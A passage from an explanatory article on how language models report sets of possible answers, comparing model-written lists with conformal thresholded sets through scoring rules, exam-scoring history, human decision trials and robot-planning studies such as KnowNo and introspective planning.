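A second prompt in the same study gives one point for removing each wrong option and deducts as many points as there are options for removing the correct one. With four options, removing an option that has probability p of being correct earns (1 − p) − 4p points on average, which is positive only if p is below 0.2. The best set is now {A, B}. In general, with a penalty of m points, it is worth keeping every option whose probability is above 1/(1 + m), so a user who wants a 5% cut-off could state a penalty of 19.

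This is another way to state a level. Comparing the sets from the two prompts would come closest to the missing test. *Check The Scoreboard* reports scores under both rules but doesn't compare set sizes, so it doesn't settle whether models respond to the penalty.

### When there are no options to choose from

An open question has no lettered options, so the user can split the work into two requests:

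> Give four different answers that might be correct.

> Which of these could be correct? (A) … (B) … (C) … (D) … (E) none of these.

Ren and colleagues build their robot's options this way. When the instruction is to put the Coke in the drawer, the first request produces steps such as putting it in the top drawer, putting it in the bottom drawer and picking up the Pepsi. Worked examples in the prompt encourage the model to give steps that differ in meaning, because two phrasings of the same plan would waste a place in the list. A program then adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the list, because models can favour certain letters. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to choose D and E more than A and B.

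The two-step form lets the model compare the candidates before it decides which to keep. However, it requires a second reply, in which the model may drop the correct answer. If the first list contains the correct answer on 85% of questions, and the second step keeps it on 95% of those, the final set contains it on only about 81% of questions.

The "none of these" option lets the model indicate that the list of candidates lacks a correct answer. If the robot's set includes this option and no listed action is right, the person can supply the correct one. In a question-answering system, though, the user learns only that the answer may not be listed. Evaluations should count sets that are right only because they include "none of these" separately from sets that contain the actual answer.

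Such a set can also be right by luck. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with a "Something else" option. When that option was correct, models sometimes chose it after faulty reasoning, presumably because their wrong result was not listed either. This happened in about 11% of the faulty outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

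A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have written the candidates. If both requests are in one conversation, the list from the first step appears as the model's own reply. This arrangement inflated confidence in the experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found the same bias in GPT-5.2. They recommend putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking how sure it is. The user can do this with a list by starting a new conversation and pasting in the candidates. The experiments covered one answer at a time, so whether this also improves the choice among several candidates remains to be tested.

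## How to score a reported set

Suppose a model answers a few hundred exam questions with bare lists of letters. The lists contain the correct answer 85% of the time and have two options on average. These two numbers don't show whether asking for lists works better than applying a cut-off to the model's probabilities. Lowering the cut-off makes the sets larger and more likely to contain the correct answer, so this method gives a curve of possible results, while a plain request for a list gives a single point.

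### Comparing a point with a curve

The table shows invented results for one model on one collection of questions.

| Sets | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 85% | 2.0 |
| Thresholded, 80% target | 80% | 1.3 |
| Thresholded, 85% target | 85% | 1.6 |
| Thresholded, 90% target | 90% | 2.0 |
| Thresholded, 95% target | 95% | 2.7 |

A fair comparison of reported and thresholded sets holds either coverage or average size fixed. The reported sets have better coverage than the thresholded sets at the 80% target and are smaller at the 95% target, but neither result shows which method is better, because coverage and size both change. The thresholded sets do better when either is held fixed. At 85% coverage, they average 1.6 options and the reported sets 2.0. At an average of 2.0 options, they cover 90% of the questions and the reported sets 85%.

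To find the matching cut-off, the user can ask the model for sets on the calibration examples, measure their coverage, and use it as the target for conformal prediction. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* to match conformal sets to lists of exactly three options. To match size instead, the user can adjust the cut-off until the conformal sets have the same average size as the model's sets on the calibration examples.

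Reported sets can also do better than the curve. Sadinle and colleagues' proof rules this out when the scores are the true probabilities, so when it happens, the scores lack some information that the lists contain. This could easily happen if the model reasons in writing before it lists its options, while the scores come from a prompt that asks for a letter straight away. A test of the two formats should therefore allow the same reasoning in both.

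Two methods can have the same coverage and average set size but suit different uses. A method that gives one option on half the questions and three on the other half averages two options, the same as a method that always gives two. But the first method lets a robot act without asking on half the questions. A comparison should therefore also report the share of sets with only one option and how often that option is correct.

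### How many questions a test needs

Measured coverage is a share of a limited number of questions, so part of it is luck. If the true coverage is p and the test has n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In one of Liang and colleagues' robot tests, the sets a model gave when simply asked for one had 82.5% coverage on 200 tasks. The margin of error is 5.3 percentage points, so the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 88%, and the test can't show whether the method falls short of an 85% target. At 90% coverage, about 860 questions are needed for a margin of 2 points, and about 3,500 for a margin of 1 point.

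Comparing two methods on the same questions needs fewer questions, as long as the tester keeps the result for each one. Suppose that reported and thresholded sets of equal size contain the answer on 82% and 86% of 200 questions. If these results came from separate samples, the difference of 4 points would have a margin of about 7. But on most questions both methods succeed or both fail, and those questions don't contribute to the difference. If only the thresholded set contains the answer on 14 questions, and only the reported set does on 6, the margin falls to about 4.3 points, which leaves the difference just short of conclusive.

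For thresholded sets, the random choice of calibration examples adds a second error. With 400 calibration examples and an 85% target, this error can be up to 3 or 4 points in either direction. Repeating the test over many random splits, as Mariya did, averages out most of it.

### When several options are valid

Coverage and size are not enough when an instruction allows several options, so Liang and colleagues use further measures for their robots. The examples in this table are based on the kinds of instruction in their tests.

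| Measure | Definition | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-set rate | Share of all sets that list every valid option and nothing else | "Bake some cookies", with a glass, a metal and a plastic tray on the counter. The set has only the glass tray, but metal is also fine. |
| Contamination rate | Share of all sets with at least one option that does not fit the instruction | For the same request, the set has the glass tray and a bag of chips. |
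| Over-ask rate | Share of clear tasks on which the set has more than one option | "Bring me a Coke." The set has Coke and Pepsi, so the robot asks a needless question. |
| Over-step rate | Share of singletons that are wrong | "Place the tray in the oven", with a metal and a plastic tray. The set has only the plastic one, so the robot puts it in the oven. |

The exact-set rate should be high and the other three rates low. One set can count as several errors. For example, the set with Coke and Pepsi is also contaminated and inexact. Liang and colleagues count unsafe options separately, so the plastic tray in the oven would also add to their unsafe rate.

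A set that is neither exact nor contaminated leaves out at least one valid option but includes no invalid ones, so subtracting both rates from 100% should give the share of sets whose only fault is under-selection. This works only if the two rates total no more than 100%. For one method, Liang and colleagues report 94.5% exact sets and 9.0% contaminated ones, which can't both be right under these definitions.

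The over-step rate is the share of singletons that are wrong, so it can be misleading when two methods produce very different numbers of singletons. Suppose one method returns 20 singletons in 100 tasks and 5 are wrong, while another returns 60 and 9 are wrong. The over-step rates are 25% and 15%, but the second method makes the robot do the wrong thing nearly twice as often.

The exact-set rate is also strict. If a question has six valid answers, a set with five of them scores the same as a set with none. For long lists, it is more informative to report the average share of valid answers that the sets include and the average share of listed answers that are valid.

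### The cost that a set implies

A user who knows how much a long list costs, relative to a missed answer, can combine coverage and size in one number. Suppose that a miss costs 1 and each listed option costs c, for questions with one correct answer. If option i has probability pᵢ, the expected cost of a set is

(1 − sum of pᵢ over the listed options) + c × (number of listed options).

Adding an option with probability p lowers the chance of a miss by p and raises the penalty for the list by c, so the total changes by c − p, whatever else is in the set. Including an option therefore improves the score if its probability is above c and makes no difference if it is exactly c. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods that predict sets, gives this result and traces the approach to work by Ha in the 1990s.

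For the four-option example, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the expected costs are as follows.

| Set | Chance of a miss | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A, B | 0.20 | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| A, B, C | 0.08 | **0.38** | 0.68 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The best set depends on c, the user's penalty for each option listed. It is {A, B, C} when c is between 0.08 and 0.12, and {A, B} when c is between 0.12 and 0.25. If a model replies "A, B" when asked for the possible answers, that reply suits some users and not others, and the user had no say in the value of c it implies. Every reported set implies a range of values for c in this way, unless it leaves out an option that is more probable than one it includes. The reply "A, C" leaves out B, which is more probable than C, so it isn't the best set for any value of c.

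The implied probability cutoff for including an option may also change from question to question. A model might leave out an option with a 20% probability on one question and include one with a 5% probability on the next. Including the first and leaving out the second would raise coverage without making the sets larger on average.

Users can check whether the implied penalty per option is too low for them without seeing any probabilities. They need a model that lists its options from most to least likely, and some questions with known answers. If the last option is correct on only 3% of the questions, dropping it from every list would lower coverage by 3 percentage points and shorten each list by one option, which is worth doing for anyone whose penalty per option is above 0.03.

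The same formula gives an average penalty for a whole method, which is the miss rate plus c times the average set size. In the first table, when c is 0.1, the average penalty is 0.35 for the reported sets and between 0.30 and 0.33 for the thresholded sets, depending on the target. When c is 0.2, the penalty for the reported sets is 0.55, which is lower than for the thresholded sets with the 95% target (0.59) but higher than for those with the 80% target (0.46). The comparison is therefore fair only if the thresholded sets use a cut-off that suits the value of c.

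Chzhen and colleagues note that c can be hard to choose in advance, because its value doesn't directly show what coverage or set size will result. Anyone who must meet a 95% target should calibrate for that target instead. A fixed penalty per option also suits some tasks badly. If a robot interrupts its owner whenever its set has two or more options, a third option adds little to the bother. If c is 0.1 and each interruption adds a further penalty of 0.2, the best set in the example changes from {A, B, C} to {A}.

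### What exam scoring rewards

Teachers have long worked on the same problem, because a single answer doesn't show whether a student could rule out some of the other options. Otoyo and Bush, in *Addressing the shortcomings of traditional multiple-choice tests*, trace tests that let students select several options back to a 1953 paper by Dressel and Schmid. The usual scheme for a question with n options gives n − 1 marks for selecting the correct one and deducts 1 for each wrong one selected. Selecting an option that has probability p of being correct then earns p(n − 1) − (1 − p) = pn − 1 marks on average. This is positive when p is above 1/n, so the scheme is the cost rule with c = 1/n. On a four-option question, students do best if they select every option they think has more than a 25% chance of being correct.

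In 1956, Coombs, Milholland and Womer studied the opposite format, in which students strike out the options they believe to be wrong. In the traditional scoring, a student gains 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option struck out and loses 1 for striking out the correct one. Striking out an option raises the expected score when its probability of being correct is below 1/n, so the same options remain as when students select answers. *A Comparison of Conventional and Liberal (Free-Choice) Multiple-Choice Tests* (Jennings and Bush, 2006) also treats the two formats as equivalent.

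Both schemes reward honest sets, because students get the best average mark by keeping the options they find likely enough and dropping the rest. A student who has narrowed four options down to two equally likely ones gets two-thirds of a mark for listing both. Guessing between them on an ordinary test would earn half a mark on average.

Two newer schemes avoid large deductions but lose this property. Otoyo and Bush give 1/k of a mark for a list of k options that includes the correct one, and nothing otherwise. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) tested a rule by Arnold and Arnold. On a question with n options, a student who strikes out x wrong options and keeps the correct one gets x/((n − x)(n − 1)). A student who strikes out the correct option loses 1/(n − 1), however many options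 are left.

Under the 1/k scheme, the expected mark is the average probability of the listed options. Under the Arnold and Arnold rule, it is (n × that average − 1)/(n − 1), so both schemes rank all sets in the same order. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so a student never raises their expected mark by listing more than the favourite. The table gives the expected marks for the running example, with a maximum of 1 in each scheme.

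| Set | Traditional scheme | 1/k scheme | Arnold and Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| A, B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two traditional marks are equal because B's probability is exactly 1/4. Under the other two schemes, adding B lowers the student's mark, and it would make no difference only if A and B were equally likely.

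Students still list several options under these schemes. Otoyo and Bush had computing students answer each question twice, once with a single answer and once with as many options as they liked. In 200 completed tests, the single answers scored higher 101 times and the lists 52 times. Otoyo and Bush attribute this to cautious students who added a second choice when their first was correct. Vanderoost and colleagues compared exams taken by 683 medical students and found that students under the Arnold and Arnold rule kept more than one option on about 15% to 19% of questions. A nervous student may prefer a steadier mark to a slightly higher average. But a language model trained to get the highest average mark under either scheme would learn to give single answers.

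The traditional scheme has a different drawback for scoring models, which is that it bases the penalty for each wrong option on the number of options on the page rather than on how much a miss would harm the user. With four options, it also deducts a third of a mark for listing one wrong option and a full mark for listing all three wrong ones. Jennings and Bush concede that one could argue for the reverse, and for a robot a wrong singleton is the worse error. A simpler scheme gives a model 1 point for a set that contains the answer, deducts the user's own c for each option listed, and adds a penalty for wrong singletons if the system will act on them.

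### Do people do better with sets of varying size?

All these scores assume that shorter sets are more useful to readers, and that it helps to make sets short for easy questions and longer for hard ones. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* found that sets of varying size led to more correct decisions than lists of any fixed length, but that 2022 study used simulated experts. Cresswell and colleagues tested the idea on people in a randomised trial with a preregistered main analysis.

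The trial had three tasks. Participants identified an everyday object from a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The photograph task had 20 possible answers, and the other two had 10 each. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set from the same model. All 450 participants could choose any answer, and those with help knew how often their lists contained the correct one.

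| Task | Coverage of three-option lists | Coverage of conformal sets | Average size of conformal sets | Gain in human accuracy over three-option lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The last column gives the gain in standard deviations, which measure how much participants' accuracy varied. People with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. On the emotion task, their average accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4% for people with three-option lists, although the conformal sets contained the correct answer slightly less often. Conformal sets made people significantly faster only on the names task.

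The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size showed how sure the model was. Cresswell and colleagues credit both features, but the main trial can't separate them. A follow-up on the emotion task suggests that sets with only one option matter most. With a less efficient procedure, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 options, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. For sets of the same size, people did about equally well under both procedures, but the less efficient one produced fewer one-option sets, on which people were most accurate. A model that writes two options for every question would give its readers none of this benefit.

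People can make better decisions with help and still do worse than the model alone. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was correct 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting it. The same was true of the names task. People with help beat the model alone only on the photographs.

A larger experiment from the same year had more mixed results. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten, or a conformal set. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than those with the other predictions, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images the researchers had distorted with effects such as heavy blur, snow or frost,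 which the model had not been calibrated for.

Unlike the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, this experiment compared displays that differed in more than whether their size varied. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities, and coverage also differed widely. On the easy images, the top answer was always correct, so every further option in a conformal set was a distraction. On the hard distorted images, the conformal sets contained the correct label 90% of the time in both groups, while the top ten contained it 60% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. But the conformal sets averaged 30 options in the first group and 91 in the second. Their advantage on distorted images may therefore come from higher coverage alone, and the experiment can't show whether people would prefer a varying set to a fixed list that contains the answer just as often.

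## Reported and thresholded sets compared in robot planning

Two studies of robot planning compared reported sets, which the model writes itself, with thresholded sets on the same tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In 2023, Ren and colleagues found that reported sets gave a worse trade-off between success and set size than any of the thresholded sets they tried. In 2024, Liang and colleagues found that reported sets matched the full list of valid actions about twice as often as thresholded sets did. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the reasons for the disagreement are more likely to still apply.

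### The tabletop test

Ren and colleagues had PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023, plan for a simulated robot arm. The table always held three blocks and three bowls in blue, green and yellow. The researchers made the instructions unclear in three ways and tested each separately.

| Kind of ambiguity | Example | What is unclear | Average set size with KnowNo | Tasks on which KnowNo asked for help |
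|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "move the blue object in yellow bowl" | Block or bowl | 1.18 | 18% |
| Numeric | "put some blocks in the green bowl" | Two blocks or three | 2.17 | 79% |
| Spatial | "put the yellow block next to the green bowl" | Which side of the bowl | 2.23 | 69% |

The person always wants one particular action, so the success rate here is the same as coverage.

KnowNo, in the last two columns, is the method that Ren and colleagues propose. It applies conformal prediction to the letter probabilities, with a cut-off from 400 labelled tasks. The study compared KnowNo with five alternatives:

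- Simple Set applies cumulative thresholding to the same letter probabilities.
- Ensemble Set follows the same rule with answer frequencies from 20 replies, each to a prompt with different worked examples.
- Prompt Set has the model write the set itself after a few worked examples.
- Binary has the model name one action and label it "Certain" or "Uncertain". The robot asks for help when the label is "Uncertain".
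- No Help always carries out the most probable action.

Each method planned 200 tasks of each kind, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not reach it consistently, and Prompt Set, Binary and No Help missed it by more. As the instructions became more ambiguous, all the methods except KnowNo strayed further from the target. On the spatial tasks, Prompt Set succeeded only 35% of the time, which is far too low to be due to chance if its true success rate were 85%.

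A plain request for a list gives the model no target, so Prompt Set may have missed 85% only because its lists were short. To check this, Ren and colleagues varied the target for the thresholded methods and plotted success against average set size, averaging over the three kinds of task. Prompt Set's single result was the worst on the plot. Its lists were therefore poor for their length, and thresholded sets of the same size could have given a user more success.

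The spatial result is probably due to lists that were too short. If a block can go on any of four sides of a bowl and the person has no usual favourite, a list with one side succeeds 25% of the time and a list with two succeeds 50%. A success rate of 35% would fit a model that usually names one or two sides. The worked examples may partly explain the short lists. Those that Ren and colleagues print depend on what an object is called. If the examples for the spatial tasks were similar, nothing in the prompt showed the model that "next to" leaves several positions open.

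Binary did better than Prompt Set, and at some levels of success the robot needed relatively little help, but Binary gives the robot no options to ask about. Ensemble Set also did well when the robot asked for little help, but it needed 20 times as much computation. On some tasks, none of its 20 replies contained the correct letter, so beyond a certain point asking for more help no longer raised success.

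Ren and colleagues left Prompt Set out of their experiments with real robots because it can miss the target. In a kitchen, they compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which they had adjusted to plan correctly as often as KnowNo did in simulation. Both planned correctly on 87% of the real tasks, but KnowNo asked for help on 67% and Simple Set on 81%.

### The kitchen test

Liang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, and kitchen tasks based on those of Ren and colleagues. They added trays, pans, clothes and electronic devices so that some instructions would be dangerous to follow literally. They also proposed introspective planning, a method that prepares the model with labelled tasks.

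Before the test, the model reads each labelled task together with its valid options and explains why those options are valid. A program stores the explanations. When a new task arrives, the program finds the stored tasks with the most similar wording and puts them in the prompt. The model explains which options fit the new task, then either writes the set itself or gives probabilities for the option letters, which conformal prediction thresholds to form the set.

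The table shows the results on 200 test tasks, in percent. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Exact sets | Over-asking | Over-stepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Prompt Set | 82.5 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Prompt Set with step-by-step reasoning | 87.5 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 |
| Introspective planning, written set | 96.5 | 67.5 | 93.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
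| Introspective planning, conformal set | 87.5 | 63.0 | 58.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |

KnowNo's and Prompt Set's sets contained the intended action about equally often, so the two methods are compared at close to equal coverage. Prompt Set asked for help much less often. On clear tasks, where the robot has no reason to ask, KnowNo asked about half the time and Prompt Set almost never did. Prompt Set also listed exactly the valid options on 73.5% of tasks, 36 percentage points more than KnowNo. The paper's text reports this gain as 19.5%, which is actually the gap between Prompt Set and the written sets of introspective planning.

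Prompt Set over-stepped roughly 27 times and KnowNo roughly 16, although their over-stepping rates are similar. The rate is a share of singletons, and Prompt Set produced more of them. It asked no question on about 74 tasks, compared with about 45 for KnowNo. A user who fears a wrong action more than an unnecessary question could still prefer KnowNo.

Letting the model reason before it wrote the set raised the success rate by 5 points and the rate of exact sets by 5.5 points. It also made the robot ask more questions on clear tasks, though still far fewer than with KnowNo.

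### A stronger model, and different tasks

GPT-4 Turbo may write better lists because it is a stronger model than PaLM-2L. Liang and colleagues also ran the same methods on GPT-3.5, so this can be checked on the same tasks. The next table gives the percentages of success, requests for help and exact sets for KnowNo and Prompt Set. The "original" tasks have the same mix as those of Ren and colleagues, and the "extended" ones include the added safety tasks.

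| Model and tasks | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help | KnowNo: exact | Prompt Set: success | Prompt Set: help | Prompt Set: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 83.0 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 77.0 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-3.5, extended | 84.5 | 94.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4, original | 83.0 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4, extended | 84.5 | 77.5 | 37.5 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 73.5 |
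| GPT-4, safety-critical tasks only | 83.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 55.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 |

The stronger model raised Prompt Set's success by 13 points on both the original and the extended tasks. KnowNo's success did not change, because its cut-off adapts to the model. With GPT-3.5, however, KnowNo asked for help on 94% of the extended tasks. Thresholds are hard to apply to GPT-3.5 because it is biased towards the letters D and E.

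With GPT-3.5, the written sets contained the intended action less often than the thresholded ones, as in the tabletop test. But Prompt Set also asked for less help, so this doesn't show that its sets were worse at equal size. On the original tasks, KnowNo's success rate was 6 points higher and its help rate 4.5 points higher, and a user could reasonably choose either method. With GPT-4 on the same tasks, Prompt Set succeeded more often and asked for less help, which makes it the better method there.

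But the model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 falls 28 points behind KnowNo on the safety-critical tasks in the last row of the table. Some of those instructions are dangerous, such as a request to put a metal bowl in the microwave, and the prompt tells the model to choose "an option not listed here" for them. Others leave out a detail that the model has to infer from what is safe, such as which of two trays can go in the oven. A model that takes the instructions literally may write a short, confident list without the safe action. Prompt Set asked for help on only 43% of these tasks.

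Step-by-step reasoning lowered success on the safety-critical tasks from 55% to 47% and raised the share of sets with an unsafe option from 31% to 54%. With reasoning, the robot asked on only 30% of tasks. KnowNo kept its success rate near the target partly by including more options, but 64% of its sets contained an unsafe one, which the person then has to recognize as dangerous and reject. Liang and colleagues' written introspective sets reached 93% success on these tasks, and only 6% of the sets contained an unsafe option.

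The difference between tabletop and kitchen tasks probably matters as well. Many kitchen instructions are unclear because two objects on the counter fit the same word, and a model can find both in the list of objects. In the spatial tabletop tasks, a vague direction requires the model to work out positions that nobody has mentioned. Prompt Set's 35% on these tasks is also far below its 77% and 69.5% with GPT-3.5 in the kitchen. Neither study fully separates the effect of the model from the effect of the tasks, because Ren and colleagues did not try Prompt Set in the kitchen, and Liang and colleagues ran only conformal methods on the tabletop tasks.

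Chance explains little of the disagreement. If the 200-task results are treated as separate samples, the difference in success between KnowNo and Prompt Set on the extended tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 2-point gap there could be due to chance. Prompt Set's 7-point lead on the original tasks is borderline. The gaps in exact sets (36 points, with a margin of about 9) and in requests for help (14.5 points, with a similar margin) are too large to be due to chance.

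### One intended action, or every valid one

The two studies also use metrics that favour different sets. Ren and colleagues report success, set size and requests for help, which all favour a short set containing the intended action. Liang and colleagues add the exact-set rate.

A kitchen example from Ren and colleagues shows how much these standards can differ. There are three bags of chips on the counter, and the robot is told to bring a bag of chips. KnowNo's set contains only the multigrain chips. Ren and colleagues count this as a success because any bag satisfies the instruction and the robot avoids a needless question. By Liang and colleagues' standard, the set is incomplete because it leaves out two valid options.

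In another example, the person wants a soda put in a drawer but does not say which one. KnowNo returns only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which is what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues point out that the model is biased towards the top drawer. The set counts as a success, but it would have failed if the person had meant the middle drawer.

KnowNo's low exact-set rate is therefore partly a result of its calibration target. Its cut-off has to include one intended action on 85% of tasks, and including the others doesn't count towards that target. Prompt Set asks for every option that is possibly correct, which is much closer to what the exact-set rate measures. This explains why Prompt Set led on exact sets even with GPT-3.5, when it was behind on success.

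The difference in scoring can't explain the success results, though. Prompt Set was 50 points below the target on the spatial tabletop tasks and 7 points ahead of KnowNo on the original kitchen tasks with GPT-4. Both comparisons use the share of sets that contain the intended action.

### Probabilities that split between valid options

KnowNo prompts the model to choose the single correct option, so the probabilities of the answer letters must add up to 1. If two actions are equally valid, neither can have a probability much above one half. In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues illustrate this with the microwave example, in which the plastic bowl gets a probability of 0.44 and the metal bowl 0.41.

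This makes it hard to find one cut-off for all tasks. In an illustration by Liang and colleagues, someone asks the robot to bake cookies, and both a metal and a glass tray would be safe. The model gives the metal tray 0.58, the glass tray 0.32 and every other option 0.04 or less, so a cut-off of 0.15 keeps exactly the two valid options. On a clear task, however, the model might give the right action 0.75 and a wrong one 0.20. The same cut-off would keep both, and the robot would ask a needless question. Raising the cut-off to 0.35 would prevent that question but remove the glass tray from the first set. A model that writes a list can avoid this problem because it can assess each option separately.

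Liang and colleagues give examples of KnowNo making both kinds of error. When a person asked for "the sponge" and there were a clean one and a dirty one on the counter, KnowNo's set contained only the clean sponge. When a person asked for a bowl to go on the stove, the set contained the metal bowl, the plastic bowl and "an option not listed here", although only the metal bowl was safe.

Introspective planning provides a better test, because the model explains the options first whether it writes the set or supplies letter probabilities. With the same model, tasks and method of explanation, 93.0% of the written sets were exact, compared with 58.0% of the conformal ones. KnowNo's lack of an explanation step therefore can't be the main reason for its low exact-set rate. Making the model choose one letter, then using a cut-off to turn the probabilities into a set, makes the set less likely to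 be exact.

It is less clear how much of that loss comes from splitting the probabilities, because the cut-off was also set for 85% coverage of a single action, and a different target would have given different sets. Liang and colleagues say their conformal method is limited by its assumption that only one option can be right, and they tried to remove that assumption. They asked the model about combinations of options, such as "A and C", and took the probability that it would call each combination the exact list of valid options. Conformal prediction then kept every combination with a high enough probability.

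A robot using this version acts alone only if a single combination remains and that combination has one option. The version was very cautious, and Liang and colleagues judged it less effective than the ordinary conformal method. Splitting does handicap letter probabilities, but this attempt shows that removing it is not enough. The model may be worse at judging a whole list with a yes or no than at writing a list.

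### What 400 labelled tasks can buy

Prompt Set needs only the few worked examples in its prompt, while KnowNo also needs 400 labelled tasks for calibration. Introspective planning uses 400 labelled tasks too, so comparing its written sets with KnowNo is fairer. With its written sets, introspective planning succeeded on 96.5% of the extended tasks and asked for help on 67.5%. KnowNo succeeded on 84.5% and asked for help on 77.5%, and a higher target would have made it ask more often. On these tasks, the labelled data helped more when used in the prompt than when used to set KnowNo's cut-off.

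The correct answers seem to be the valuable part of the stored tasks. Liang and colleagues also tested Retrieval-Q-CoT, which stores explanations that the model wrote without seeing which options were valid. It reached 88.0% success and 81.5% exact sets, barely more than step-by-step reasoning with no stored tasks. They attribute the small gain to misleading explanations that no human feedback had corrected.

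However, introspective planning needs every valid option labeled, while conformal calibration needs only the action the person intended. Introspective planning may not need all 400 tasks, because results on GPT-3.5 improved little beyond 200. Its prompts are also longer, so planning the original kitchen tasks with GPT-4 cost $9.80, compared with $4.80 for KnowNo.

Liang and colleagues used 100 unfamiliar scenes and instructions to test whether stored examples help less when a robot meets something new. With GPT-4, the written introspective sets succeeded on 92% of these and were exact on 84%, compared with 99.5% and 94.5% on the original tasks. KnowNo succeeded on 85% of the unfamiliar cases and was exact on 37%. The paper's GPT-4 figures for Prompt Set in this test are identical to its GPT-3.5 figures, probably because of a copying error. With GPT-3.5, Prompt Set succeeded on 73% and KnowNo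 on 80%, which is below KnowNo's target of 85%.

The written sets still have no guarantee. A user who needs 99% success can lower KnowNo's cut-off and accept more questions, but introspective planning has no comparable setting unless the user switches back to its conformal version. That version succeeded on 87.5% of the extended tasks and asked for help on 63.0%. Prompt Set with step-by-step reasoning had the same success rate, asked for help on 67.0% and over-stepped more often, but gave many more exact sets. A thresholded set can therefore still be the better choice if the robot needs only the intended action, not a complete list.

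### Later robot planners

Later studies repeated parts of these comparisons, but none described here retested Prompt Set. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version. They tested KnowNo, two other conformal methods and Binary on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. In most cases, Binary's answers contained the intended action more often than the conformal sets did. Every conformal method's sets overlapped by less than 20% with the objects a person would hesitate between.

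These results understate how well conformal prediction did, because Ivanova and colleagues searched each set for keywords from the intended action. A set that contains only "an option not listed here" would presumably fail that search, even when it is correct by KnowNo's rules. When they ran GPT-3.5 on 300 of the simpler kitchen tasks from the original study, KnowNo succeeded on 79% and asked for help on 80%, which they consider consistent with the original results. The other methods did worse than KnowNo on these tasks, so the ranking of a written judgement and a threshold again changed with the tasks.

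Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, came closer to testing a reported set. On the kitchen tasks, they asked Llama-3.3-70B which object and place the person could mean, and treated the instruction as ambiguous if it chose more than one of either. They compared this yes-or-no signal with the probability of KnowNo's top option but did not build conformal sets.

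The written judgement tracked success better than the probability did, with a rank correlation of 0.433 against 0.336 (1 is perfect). The probability did slightly better on a measure of how much success improves as the robot asks for more help, at 0.395 against 0.371, because a probability can rank all the tasks, while a yes or no only sorts them into two groups. Combining the two raised the second measure to 0.501, so each contained information that the other lacked.

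Other recent work makes different comparisons. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) addresses the large sets and frequent questions that conformal planners produce at high targets, but it compares its method with other ways to train a model, not with written sets. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) compares a robot for which GPT-5.1 decides when to ask a question with one that relies on a separate estimate of uncertainty. Like Binary, that design tests how well a model decides when to ask, without requiring it to list the possible answers. The most informative missing experiment is therefore to rerun Prompt Set with a current model on the spatial tabletop tasks, where it once succeeded only 35% of the time.

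## Reported sets that leave out correct answers

Prompt Set's success rate on the spatial tabletop tasks was only 35%, probably because its lists were too short. Two benchmarks from 2025 found that models also give sets that are too small on other kinds of question. In SATA-BENCH, models must name every correct option, and most name too few. In FermiEval, models must give a range that contains an unknown number with a stated probability, and the ranges miss it far too often. FermiEval better tests whether models allow for their own uncertainty, because each question has one right answer that the model may not know.

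### Naming every correct option

For *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,604 "select all that apply" questions. Each question has a text, such as a news report, a biomedical abstract or an EU law, and 3 to 15 options, at least two of which fit the text. In the standard prompt, the researchers tell the model that there is more than one correct answer and ask it to reason step by step and give the letters of all the correct options.

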